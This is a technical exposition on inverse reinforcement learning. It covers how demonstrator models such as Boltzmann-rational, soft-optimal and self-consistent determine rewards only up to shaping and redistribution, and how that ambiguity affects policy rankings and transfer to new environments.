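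Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward "myopic". They prove that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, fitting a reward of this form is the same optimisation problem as behavioural cloning, which fits the policy directly by maximum likelihood without inferring a reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator. These methods make the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which amounts to treating the reward as the log-policy.

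The table shows the soft-optimal policy for the two-branch example at β = 1 and three of the rewards that produce it.

| State and action | Probability | Original reward | Log-policy as reward | Payment for the trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a at S (leads to X) | 0.526 | 0 | −0.643 | 0 |
| b at S (leads to Y) | 0.474 | 0 | −0.746 | 13.95 |
| either action at X | 0.5 | 0 | −0.693 | 10 |
| better action at Y | 0.924 | 0.5 | −0.079 | −5 |
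| worse action at Y | 0.076 | −2 | −2.579 | −7.5 |

The values (V(S), V(X), V(Y)) are (1.267, 0.693, 0.579) for the original reward, (0, 0, 0) for the log-policy, and (10.267, 10.693, −4.921) for the last column. For example, the original reward for b at S is −0.746 + 1.267 − 0.9 × 0.579 = 0.

The demonstrator slightly prefers X under both rewards, but for different reasons. The original reward is zero for either trip, and X is preferred because it offers two equally good options. When the log-policy is used as the reward, X and Y have the same value, but the trip to X has a smaller penalty.

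The reward in the last column also appeared among those that explain the Boltzmann-rational policy, although that policy goes to Y more often. This reward differs from the original only by potential shaping, which changes neither demonstrator's behaviour.

### The cells are the same as before

A soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution, neither of which changes the policy. Shaping lowers the soft Q-values in each state by Φ(s), as it does for Q*, because lowering all the values in a state by Φ(s) lowers their log-sum-exp by the same amount.

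The converse follows the proof for Boltzmann-rational policies, with the log-policy in place of the advantages. If R₁ and R₂ produce the same soft-optimal policy, the inversion formula holds for both, with the same log-policy but with their own soft value functions V₁ and V₂. Subtracting one formula from the other and writing Φ = V₁ − V₂ gives

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

The two rewards therefore differ only by shaping and redistribution. In a terminal state both rewards are zero, so V₁ and V₂ are equal and Φ is zero, as the definition of shaping requires.

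Cao and colleagues established this in 2021 for rewards that depend on the state and action. They describe the cell by its value functions and contrast this with potential shaping, which does not cover all the rewards that explain an optimal policy. For a soft-optimal policy the two descriptions coincide, because choosing V is the same as shaping the log-policy by the potential −V. Skalse and colleagues extended the theorem to rewards that also depend on the next state, which makes redistribution possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended it to infinite sets of states and actions, over a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the trajectories also do not determine the rewards for steps that occur with probability zero.

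The invariance partition is therefore the same for maximum-causal-entropy and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators at every β, but which set of rewards in that partition explains a given policy depends on the demonstrator model.

### Picking one reward from the cell

The observer can use any reward in the cell to compare policies in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Other uses require a single reward, and to choose one the observer must add a condition that the demonstrations cannot provide.

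Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor. In Rust's problem the anchor is replacing the engine. If the anchor action c(s) has zero reward, the inversion formula becomes an equation for V alone:

V(s) = γ E[V(s') | s, c(s)] − (1/β) log π(c(s)|s).

This has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, and it has exactly one solution. Once the observer has V, the inversion formula gives all the other rewards.

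If the anchor's true reward is not zero, treating it as zero also distorts the rewards recovered at other states. In the two-branch example, suppose the observer uses a as the anchor at S and either action as the anchor at X, all of which have zero true reward. From the same behaviour, the observer then infers a reward of 0.45 for the trip to Y if the anchor at Y is the better action, and −1.8 if it is the worse one.

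*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the anchor to a condition on a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the observer chooses the weights ν and the target g. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor. Equal weights and a target of zero make the rewards in each state add up to zero, which in the two-branch example gives 1.25 and −1.25 at Y, and 0.34 for a and −0.34 for b at S. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also proves that a condition of this kind leaves exactly one reward.

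To compute this reward, the observer first estimates the policy π by classification. With β = 1, the observer then treats log π − g as a reward and uses regression to estimate the action values of an agent that follows ν. The recovered reward is each action value minus the ν-weighted average of the action values in that state, plus g. In experiments, this method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires a fixed anchor action, and it remained accurate as the number of actions grew. Anchor actions that the demonstrator rarely takes are a problem because their log-probabilities are hard to estimate.

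The target g can also come from data. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could give the average reward in each state. The condition is then based on measurement rather than convention alone, but it requires information beyond the doctors' choices.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the reward in the cell that has the smallest average squared value, weighting each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. They prove that exactly one reward achieves this minimum. At the junction between the two rooms, where all rewards are zero, this method returns zero. It would also return zero if the agent received 9 for entering the ten-exit room and −10 for leaving it, since at γ = 0.9 those rewards are a shaping of zero. The demonstrator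 behaves the same way in both cases, so its behaviour is no evidence for the smaller reward.

Belomestny and colleagues proved that the least-squares reward is stable when the transition probabilities are known, meaning that errors in the estimated policy cause errors in the reward that are not much larger. If the observer also has to estimate the transition probabilities, that adds further errors.

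Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward, for instance by letting it depend only on the state. Kang distinguishes this from a normalisation such as the anchor condition, which every cell can satisfy, whereas a restriction can be false. For example, no reward that depends only on the state explains the two-branch policy, because both actions at Y lead to the same state but the demonstrator prefers one.

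Even where a state-only reward fits, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. They proved that in a deterministic environment, the observer can determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method, depends on a restriction of this kind. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from an imitator's, while training the imitator to make them harder to distinguish. Kang shows that once the imitator matches the demonstrator exactly, the score inside the classifier equals log π(a|s), which the observer could estimate directly from choice frequencies. Separating that score into a reward and a potential requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions,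 and states that are sufficiently connected and covered by the data. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity from shaping remains.

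## When the remaining ambiguity matters

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the use of the inferred reward. If walking is optimal under every reward function that fits a commuter's behaviour, an observer who only wants to know how the commuter should get to work doesn't need to know which one is true. Let f be the demonstrator model and g the thing the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The demonstrations are sufficient for computing g if f is no more ambiguous than g, meaning that any two rewards that produce the same behaviour also give the same answer. The invariance partition of g groups together the rewards that give the same answer. Skalse and colleagues call this partition the ambiguity tolerance of the application.

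### Two standards for a good enough reward

A lenient standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. An agent that perfectly maximises the inferred reward then also maximises the true one. A stricter standard requires the ordering of all policies by J(π), the average return of policy π over the possible starting states, to be the same under both rewards.

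*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that, if the agent can reach every state, two rewards order all policies alike exactly when they differ by potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. These transformations preserve the order because redistribution leaves every J(π) unchanged, shaping shifts them all by the same amount, and a positive factor scales them all equally.

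For the converse, let η(s,a,s') be the discounted number of times a policy makes each transition. Its value is then a weighted sum of rewards:

J(π) = Σ η(s,a,s') R(s,a,s').

The lists η that policies can produce form a convex set, because any mixture of two such lists is also the list of some policy. If two linear functions rank the points of a convex set the same way, then on that set one is a positive multiple c of the other plus a constant. The reward R₂ − cR₁ therefore gives every policy the same value. Under this reward, no action is better than another in any state, so all advantages are zero and the expected reward is V(s) − γ E[V(s')], where V is the value function. Shaping the zero reward gives the same expected reward, so R₂ and cR₁ differ only by shaping and redistribution.

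Skalse and Abate compare this with a standard result about utility: two utility functions rank all lotteries over a set of outcomes the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A policy resembles a lottery over paths, but an agent cannot choose every lottery, because the environment determines the probabilities of the next states. Redistribution can therefore change the returns of individual paths without changing the ordering of policies.

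### What each demonstrator reveals

Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators meet the stricter standard in the environment where they were observed. For each type of demonstrator, rewards that produce the same behavior differ only by shaping and redistribution, so they order policies the same way. This ordering doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, so the observer can recover it without knowing β.

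A maximally supportive optimal demonstrator reveals which policies are optimal, but usually not how the others rank. Shaping and redistribution leave every advantage A*(s,a) unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same number. To rank the policies, the observer therefore needs the ratios between the advantages of suboptimal actions, which optimal behaviour does not reveal.

If the whole problem contains only one suboptimal action, there are no ratios to find, and the optimal policy determines how the reward orders all policies. A problem with one state and two actions never has more than one. Skalse and Abate proved that in every larger problem, some rewards have the same optimal policies but order the other policies differently. With three states and two actions, 7 of the 27 cells have at most one suboptimal action. In the other 20, the optimal policies don't determine the ordering.

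The two-branch example has two suboptimal actions, the trip to X and the worse action at Y. An agent that starts at S has three plans, if we treat the equally good actions at X as one. The table gives each plan's return under the three rewards that explained the optimal demonstrator.

| Plan | Original reward | Payment for the trip | Escape from X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Y, take the better action | 0.45 | 95.50 | −0.9 |
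| Go to X | 0 | 9 | −900 |
| Go to Y, take the worse action | −1.8 | 95.49 | −1.8 |

All three rewards put the same plan first, but the original ranks the other two plans in the opposite order from the other rewards.

Suppose an engineer gives one of these rewards to a robot that cannot perform the better action at Y. Under the original reward, the robot should go to X and get 0. Under either of the others, it goes to Y and takes the worse action, which gets −1.8 under the original reward, the worst result available. With the right ordering of policies, the engineer could find the best one the robot can follow. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms also often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering.

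The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal demonstrator would have ruled out both misleading rewards. The payment of 13.95 for the trip fits that behaviour. It gives the three plans returns of 9.45, 9 and 7.2, each exactly 9 more than under the original reward.

### A distance between reward functions

Swapping two nearly equal policies is a much smaller error than reversing the whole ordering of policies. The Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards can be a misleading measure of this error. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a distant list with the same ordering. Multiplying by 0.001 and by −0.001 produces two lists that are close together but have opposite orderings.

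Skalse and Abate instead define a family of distances called STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison". The calculation has three steps:

- Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix a policy π, the same for both rewards, and use its advantages A^π(s,a) under each.
- Normalise: divide each representative by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
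- Measure: take the distance between the two results.

Using half the Euclidean distance in the last step gives a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the two rewards order all policies the same way and 1 when they order them in exactly opposite ways. If the angle between the two representatives is θ, the distance is sin(θ/2), which is about 0.71 for a right angle.

The distance limits how much harm the wrong reward can do. Suppose R₁ is the true reward, and someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and Abate proved that the loss satisfies

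J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂),

where U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. They also proved a matching lower bound, which says that for some such pair of policies the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the range of J₁ times the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

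In the two-branch example, with the advantages of the uniformly random policy as representatives, the original reward is at a distance of 0.79 from both the payment of 100 and the escape from X, while those two are only 0.0005 apart. The reasons for going to Y differ greatly between them, but under both, the choice at S matters far more than the choice at Y, so they order policies almost identically.

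The diameter of a cell is the greatest distance between any two rewards in it. Under the two noisy models, every cell has diameter 0. Under the optimality model, some cells do too, such as the one where all actions tie, but others have a positive diameter. Skalse and Abate did not calculate the largest diameter, which depends on the environment and the chosen distance, but they expect it to be large in most cases. In the two-branch example, the optimal demonstrator's cell has a diameter of about 0.84 under the distance used above. The rewards farthest apart in that cell are those under which going to X is almost the only mistake that matters and those under which almost the only one is taking the worse action at Y.

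### Using the reward in a different environment

These guarantees hold only for the transition probabilities and discount factor under which the demonstrator acted. Changing the distribution of starting states does not affect them, because rewards that give the same ordering of policies, or the same optimal policies, for one distribution also do so for any other. Skalse and Abate proved that even an arbitrarily small change in the transitions or the discount factor can have the largest possible effect. For all three demonstrator models, every cell then has diameter 1 when measured in the changed environment. In their 2023 paper, they had presumed that a slight change would have only a slight effect.

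Ambiguity about the reward matters when transitions change because reward can be redistributed among the possible next states without changing its expected value under the original transitions. Suppose a courier can stay at home for a reward of 0 or go out, and the street is equally likely to be dry or wet. Under reward A, going out is worth 1 in either weather. Under reward B, it is worth −99 on a dry street and 101 on a wet one. Going out is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so the courier behaves the same way under A and B in all three demonstrator models.

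Now the courier moves to a town where the street is dry 51 per cent of the time. Going out is still worth 1 under reward A, but under reward B it is worth

0.51 × (−99) + 0.49 × 101 = −1.

The optimal choice is to go out under reward A and to stay at home under reward B. Because this is the only decision, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite order, so their distance is 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's next-state probabilities differ between the two environments, redistributing reward among the possible next states can keep the action's expected reward fixed in the old environment while giving it any value in the new one. These two requirements are linear equations in the next-state rewards, and they always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Even if the probabilities change for only one action, its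 expected reward in the new environment could be large or negative enough to outweigh everything else.

However, a slight change in the probabilities does this much damage only if the rewards are extreme. For the courier, the difference between the wet and dry rewards has to be 2 divided by the change in probability, which is 200 for a change of 0.01 and 2,000 for a change of 0.001. If no reward is larger than B in size, moving a probability of δ from some next states to others can change an expected reward by at most 2Bδ. An observer who can justify such a limit therefore has some protection against small changes. The theorem describes the worst case, and Skalse and Abate note that an observer may do better if the true reward is likely to be simple or sparse and the learning method favours such rewards.

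When the environment changes more, the ambiguity can matter even without extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid in which an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always goes straight, so the first reward encourages moving right and the second discourages it.

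A change in the discount factor matters because of shaping. The terms that shaping adds along a path cancel only if the agent discounts at the same rate as the observer's formula. In the two-branch example, the shaped reward that gives 13.95 for the move to Y makes X worth 10 and Y worth −5. Under this reward, going to Y is better at γ = 0.9, by 9.45 to 9. At γ = 0.95, going to X is better, since it is worth 9.5 and going to Y is worth 13.95 − 4.75 = 9.2. Under the original reward, going to Y is still better at γ = 0.95, by 0.475 to 0.

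A smaller change in the discount factor again requires larger numbers. For the recommendation to switch at γ = 0.901, X would have to be worth over 450 more than Y. The discount factor makes no difference when the agent's actions do not affect the next state, because the agent never has to choose between a reward now and a better position later.

### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

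The courier example depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change it, and rewards A and B cannot both be candidates. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their strong result relies on rewards that vary with the next state.

Shaping still leaves some ambiguity. Averaged over the next states, the term it adds is γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), which depends only on the state and action, as required. But the average uses the old transition probabilities. In a new environment, the reward differs from a correctly shaped one by

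γ ( E_old[Φ(s')] − E_new[Φ(s')] ),

and this error can change the ordering. By contrast, shaping that pays γΦ(s') for the next state the agent actually enters is harmless under any transition probabilities. Restricting the reward to states and actions therefore removes one source of error but makes shaping sensitive to the environment.

Errors from shaping are much more constrained than errors from redistribution, because they all come from one function Φ with a single number per state, whereas redistribution could give every changed action a separate arbitrary reward. But they can still reverse a decision. In the two-branch example, another reward that fits both noisy demonstrators gives −13.05 for action b, the trip to Y, then −10 at X and 5 or 2.5 at Y. Under this reward, going to Y is worth −8.55 and going to X is worth −9, so Y is better. If b now leads to X 5 per cent of the time, its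 value falls to −9.23 and going to X becomes better. Under the original reward, b is still better, with a value of 0.43 compared with 0 for going to X.

Stronger restrictions on the reward can remove more of the ambiguity. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, shaping cannot turn one candidate reward into another, and a different discount factor does no harm. Skalse and Abate stress that such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them.

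The observer can also look for a second demonstrator with the same reward in a different environment. In the version where b sometimes leads to X, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would choose b 61 per cent of the time under the original reward and 44 per cent under the alternative. Demonstrations from this version would therefore help the observer tell the two rewards apart, even though the same change to the environment made the first set of demonstrations unreliable.

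*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if at least two demonstrators share a reward and their transition probabilities differ enough, the observer can learn a reward that works under any transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues had earlier guaranteed this only for an observer with full access to the demonstrators' policies. The 2024 paper also provides an algorithm that learns from demonstrations, and shows that one demonstrator can be enough when the transition probabilities change only slightly and a further condition holds.

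Two demonstrators would not be enough if rewards could vary freely with the next state. Each environment reveals at most one average reward per action, and an action with three possible outcomes has three separate rewards.

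## Whether a noisy demonstrator expects its own later noise

In the two-branch example, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator usually goes to Y because it ignores its own later noise, while the soft-optimal one slightly prefers X because it counts that noise as a benefit. But someone who often makes mistakes might expect to make more and see them only as harmful.

### Three ways to value a later state

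Suppose a state offers actions worth x(a), and the demonstrator will choose between them by a softmax with probabilities p(a). When it decides whether to go there, it could value the state in any of these ways:

- the maximum, M = max x(a)
- the average, B = Σ p(a) x(a)
- the log-sum-exp, L = (1/β) log Σ exp(β x(a)).

The maximum, M, leaves out the demonstrator's later noise. The average, B, is what the demonstrator will actually collect, so noise counts as error. The log-sum-exp, L, is that average plus the entropy bonus. These values satisfy B ≤ M ≤ L, and with m actions, B and L both lie within (1/β) log m of M.

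These rules predict different choices only when one choice leads to another. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, considers a person who picks a menu and later picks an option from it. If her choices vary because her tastes do, a menu is worth the expected maximum, and she gains from more options. If they vary because she makes mistakes, it is worth the average, and she can lose from more options.

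Ke derives the average by assuming foresight, meaning that the person treats a menu exactly like the lottery that her own choice from it would produce. She may know how often and how badly she errs without being able to stop. Ke's example is an investor who knows that she does not always invest well.

Economists make a similar distinction about self-control. A naive procrastinator believes they will start tomorrow, while a sophisticated one expects to delay again and asks a friend to set a deadline. Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans and others in 2016 on inferring rewards from people who discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. Such people can be naive or sophisticated. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is naive in the same sense, because it does not expect its own later noise.

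### The self-consistent Boltzmann demonstrator

The sophisticated version applies a softmax to the action values of its own noisy policy:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q^π(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q^π(s,b)),

where Q^π(s,a) is the return from taking a in s and then following π. This is the self-consistent Boltzmann demonstrator. Chan and colleagues use this model in their simulations but call it "Boltzmann-rational", so the name alone does not tell a reader which model a paper assumes.

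In the two-branch example with β = 1, the self-consistent demonstrator values Y at 0.310, the average reward a noisy demonstrator collects there. It therefore values the trip to Y at 0.9 × 0.310 ≈ 0.279. X has value 0 whichever action the demonstrator takes there, so the demonstrator goes to Y with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.279) ≈ 0.569. The table compares all four demonstrators.

| | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Self-consistent | Soft-optimal |
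| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value it gives X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Value it gives Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.579 |
| Value gap at S (b minus a) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.279 | −0.103 |
| Probability of b at S | 1 | 0.611 | 0.569 | 0.474 |
| Probability of the better action at Y | 1 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| Average return from S | 0.45 | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.132 |

The noisy demonstrators behave identically at Y, where no further choice follows. They differ only at S.

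The self-consistent demonstrator predicts its own behaviour correctly but earns less than the Boltzmann-rational one. Y is better than X even after allowing for mistakes, but both demonstrators go there too rarely because their choice at S is noisy. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator overestimates Y, which partly corrects for this. The self-consistent demonstrator earns more if the actions at Y are instead worth 0.1 and −1. A noisy demonstrator then averages −0.17 at Y and should avoid it, but the Boltzmann-rational one still goes there 52 per cent of the time and the self-consistent one 46 per cent.

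Foresight also changes how much reward a demonstrator would give up for a helper that always chooses the better action at Y. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would give up none, since it expects to choose correctly anyway, while the self-consistent one would give up as much as 0.19, the average reward it loses through mistakes there.

### Expectations that fulfil themselves

The definition of the self-consistent demonstrator is circular, because its policy depends on its action values, which depend on its policy. In the two-branch example, we can avoid this circularity by working backwards from X and Y. This doesn't work for an agent that can return to the same state, because there is no last step to start from.

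At least one solution always exists, because the softmax of a policy's action values changes continuously with the policy, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind maps some policy to itself. But there may be several solutions. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, found a decision process with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98 that has two solutions for a range of β. They knew of no earlier published example.

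They also ran SARSA on this process with β = 16.55. SARSA updates each action value using the next action the agent actually takes. The estimated values never settled because random variation in the updates kept pushing them from one solution towards the other.

An even simpler problem shows how this can happen. An agent in a room can stay, which earns 0.2 and leaves it in the room, or leave, which earns nothing and ends the process. Let γ = 0.98 and β = 1, and let q be the value of staying. Since leaving is worth zero, the agent stays with probability 1/(1 + e^−q), and self-consistency requires

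q = 0.2 + 0.98 q / (1 + e^−q).

This equation has three solutions.

| Value of staying | Probability of staying at each step |
| --- | --- |
| 0.52 | 63% |
| 2.99 | 95% |
| 9.98 | 99.995% |

If the agent expects to leave soon by mistake, staying earns it little, so it has little reason to avoid the mistake and soon leaves, as it expected. If it expects to stay for a long time, leaving would reduce its return by almost 10, so it hardly ever leaves, and this expectation is also correct.

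Repeated substitution can reach different solutions depending on the starting value. The value of staying rises to 0.52 when the process starts from zero and falls to 9.98 when it starts from the optimal value of 10. Any small error moves the process away from the solution at 2.99. Chan and colleagues computed their demonstrator's values by repeated updates with γ = 0.99, so their starting values could also have affected which policy they simulated.

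The maximum and the log-sum-exp avoid this problem because changing every action value by at most Δ changes either of them by at most Δ. The average can change by more. At Y, raising the better action from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowering the worse one from −2 to −2.1 raises the average by 0.12, because the better action is now worth more and the demonstrator also takes it more often. With two actions per state, the average can change by at most about 1.2Δ, so a discount factor γ below about 0.83 guarantees a single solution.

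Strictly, a demonstrator model must assign one policy to each reward, so the self-consistent rule qualifies only if we add a way to choose between its solutions. This choice affects predictions of behaviour from a reward, but not inference of the reward from behaviour, because the observer sees the same policy that the demonstrator expects to follow.

Learning algorithms still use the average. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) describes how averaging reduces this bias.

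### When a worse option makes a state better

A self-consistent demonstrator can prefer one menu to another even when its best and worst options are both worse. In Ke's example, with β = 1, the first menu has options worth 2.1 and 1, and the second has an option worth 2 and one that is extremely bad. The demonstrator picks the option worth 1 about a quarter of the time, so the first menu is worth 1.83. The demonstrator almost never picks the extremely bad option, so the second menu is worth nearly 2.

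When two actions differ in value by g, the demonstrator loses an average of g/(1 + e^(βg)) by sometimes choosing the worse one. At β = 1, this loss peaks at 0.28, when the gap is about 1.28. At smaller gaps each mistake does little harm, and at larger gaps mistakes are too rare to matter much.

In the two-branch example, the models therefore respond differently when the reward for the worse action at Y falls from −2 to −5. The self-consistent demonstrator then takes that action only 0.4 per cent of the time, so it goes to Y more often (60.6 per cent of the time, up from 56.9). The soft-optimal demonstrator goes to Y less often (45.8 per cent, down from 47.4) because its choice there has less entropy. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choice at S does not change.

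Ke proved that this oddity is hard to avoid. Consider three properties that the value of a two-option menu might have:

- Monotonicity: making one option better, and the other no worse, makes the menu better.
- Betweenness: the menu is worth no more than its best option and no less than its worst.
- Reducibility: as one option becomes arbitrarily bad, the value of the menu approaches the value of the other option.

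No rule for valuing a menu can satisfy betweenness, monotonicity and reducibility together if options can take any value. If two options are each worth u, the menu is worth u by betweenness. As one option gets steadily worse, the menu's value must fall below u and keep falling by monotonicity, but it must approach u again by reducibility.

The average violates monotonicity. The log-sum-exp violates betweenness, because it assigns a value of 0.693 to a state with two options worth 0. The maximum is monotonic, but not strictly, because improving an option that remains second best doesn't change the maximum.

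### Does fear of mistakes justify the entropy bonus?

Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy bonus could describe people with limited rationality. They imagine a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several connections, which is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection and slower otherwise. An optimal agent might take the route with connections, while a person who expects to make mistakes might prefer the direct train. They write that the entropy bonus roughly captures this reasoning.

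This argument distinguishes between demonstrators only if the traveller misses the connection through their own mistake. If the first train might run late, the transition probabilities already include that risk, and an optimal agent accounts for it too.

In this example, the direct train is worth 0 and the other route has one connection. The connecting route is worth 0.2 if the traveller goes straight to the right platform and 0.2 − g if they dawdle. There is no discounting, and β = 1. The table shows how much higher the connecting route's value is than the direct train's under each rule. In the last column, a passenger on the direct train also has two equally good options, such as reading or looking out of the window.

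| Cost of dawdling, g | Maximum | Average | Log-sum-exp, no choices on the direct train | Log-sum-exp, two equal options on the direct train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.40 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.49 |

At g = 1.5, the traveller dawdles 18 per cent of the time. On average, dawdling loses more than the faster route saves, so the direct train is better, as the story requires.

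If the direct train offers no further choices, the entropy bonus favours the connecting route, contrary to the story. The log-sum-exp is never below the maximum, so the extra decision makes that route look even better than it does to a traveller who never expects to dawdle.

The example works better if every state offers the same number of actions, as in Skalse and Abate's formal model. The direct passenger then has choices too, but they don't affect the journey, so the passenger can choose completely at random. The passenger with a connection has to choose carefully, which reduces their entropy bonus, so the soft-optimal demonstrator prefers the direct train.

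The entropy bonus favours the direct train even when the traveller has almost no reason to fear a mistake. At g = 10, dawdling loses so much reward that the traveller does it only about once in 22,000 trips, so averaging favours the connecting route again. The entropy bonus favours the direct train more strongly than before, because the traveller's choice at the connection is now almost certain and earns almost no bonus. Fear of mistakes is therefore better modelled by averaging, since the entropy bonus represents a dislike of having to be careful.

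Such a dislike can be reasonable. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, study a family of rules that, at β = 1, value a state with m actions at

L − κ log m,

where κ measures "choice aversion". At κ = 0 this is the log-sum-exp. At κ = 1 it equals the average reward minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's choice from a uniformly random one. They interpret this divergence as a cost of attention. Choosing at random is free, and the more reliably the agent picks the better option, the more effort it takes.

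At Y, the agent with κ = 1 gets an average reward of 0.310 but incurs an attention penalty of 0.424, for a total of −0.114. At X both are zero. It therefore prefers X, by the same amount as a soft-optimal demonstrator, because both states offer two actions and κ lowers their values equally. Whenever all states have the same number of actions, κ makes no difference to behaviour. In that case, an observer can describe a soft-optimal demonstrator as one that finds it tiring to choose carefully, without assuming that it enjoys randomness.

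Pitis offers another defense of the bonus, as the value of being able to choose. An agent that decides for itself can still change its mind, which it could not do if a lottery with the same probabilities decided for it. The derivation assumes that an extra option never makes a state worse, which someone worried about mistakes would reject. Pitis also acknowledges that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable.

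### Copied actions

A soft-optimal demonstrator prefers a room with ten exits to an otherwise identical room with one, even if the observer has just listed the same exit ten times. The maximum and the average of a state's action values do not change when the observer copies its only action.

Copying an action can still change the average if the state has other actions, because the demonstrator becomes more likely to take the copied one. Copying a good action raises the average, and copying a bad one lowers it. The table shows how often each demonstrator goes to Y in the two-branch example, with β = 1, after the observer copies actions there.

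| Actions copied at Y | Boltzmann-rational | Self-consistent | Soft-optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.1% | 56.9% | 47.4% |
| Better action | 61.1% | 58.9% | 61.9% |
| Worse action | 61.1% | 53.3% | 49.1% |
| Both | 61.1% | 56.9% | 62.7% |

Even a second copy of the worse action makes Y more attractive to the soft-optimal demonstrator, but it makes Y less attractive to the self-consistent one, which treats the copy as another way to make a mistake. If the observer copies every action at Y the same number of times, the probability of a mistake doesn't change, and neither does the average value the self-consistent demonstrator expects from Y.

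Suppose a driver can take a motorway all the way, or a main road that splits near the end into two lanes, and all three routes have the same total reward. A soft-optimal demonstrator that does not discount chooses each route a third of the time, so it takes the main road twice as often as the motorway. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) criticises the standard model for giving equally rewarding routes the same probability however much they overlap. The paper proposes a more general model that can account for the road network's structure.

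The average needs no such correction here. Two equally good lanes are worth no more than one, so self-consistent and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators both take the motorway half the time and each lane a quarter of the time.

None of the rules helps if the copies appear in the same decision, as the repainted buses do, because all the noisy demonstrators then apply the same softmax to them. Pitis describes a remedy, the nested logit model, which groups similar actions so that an added copy takes probability mainly from the actions it resembles.

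### Evidence on foresight about error

To find out whether people expect their own mistakes, researchers need to watch them choose between options that lead to different later decisions. Many experiments on noisy choice involve only one decision at a time, so they cannot distinguish Boltzmann-rational from maximum-causal-entropy behavior.

Ke's own data illustrate the limitation. In 2015 and 2016, Ke asked about 50 doctoral students in economics each year to make two choices between lotteries. One was between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and about 45 chose the larger prize. The other was between a certain $1 million and a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. About 35 chose the lottery.

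The difference in expected utility is the same in both questions, whatever the students' utilities for money. A softmax over expected utility therefore predicts the same split both times, but the students split about 90 to 10 and 70 to 30. Ke suggests that people may make more mistakes when all the options are good. Replacing the exponential with another increasing function lets the model allow for this. The students never chose between menus, though, so their answers do not show whether they foresaw their mistakes.

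Fudenberg and Strzalecki describe a decision that would reveal more. A reader can subscribe to a magazine or decide each week whether to buy it. If price is ignored and an issue is worth 1 more than skipping it, someone who decides weekly at β = 1 skips 27 per cent of issues. With two issues to come and γ = 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational reader would subscribe half the time, because they value the two plans equally. A self-consistent reader would subscribe 61 per cent of the time, to avoid skipping issues by mistake. A soft-optimal reader would subscribe only 37 per cent of the time, because subscribing removes later choices.

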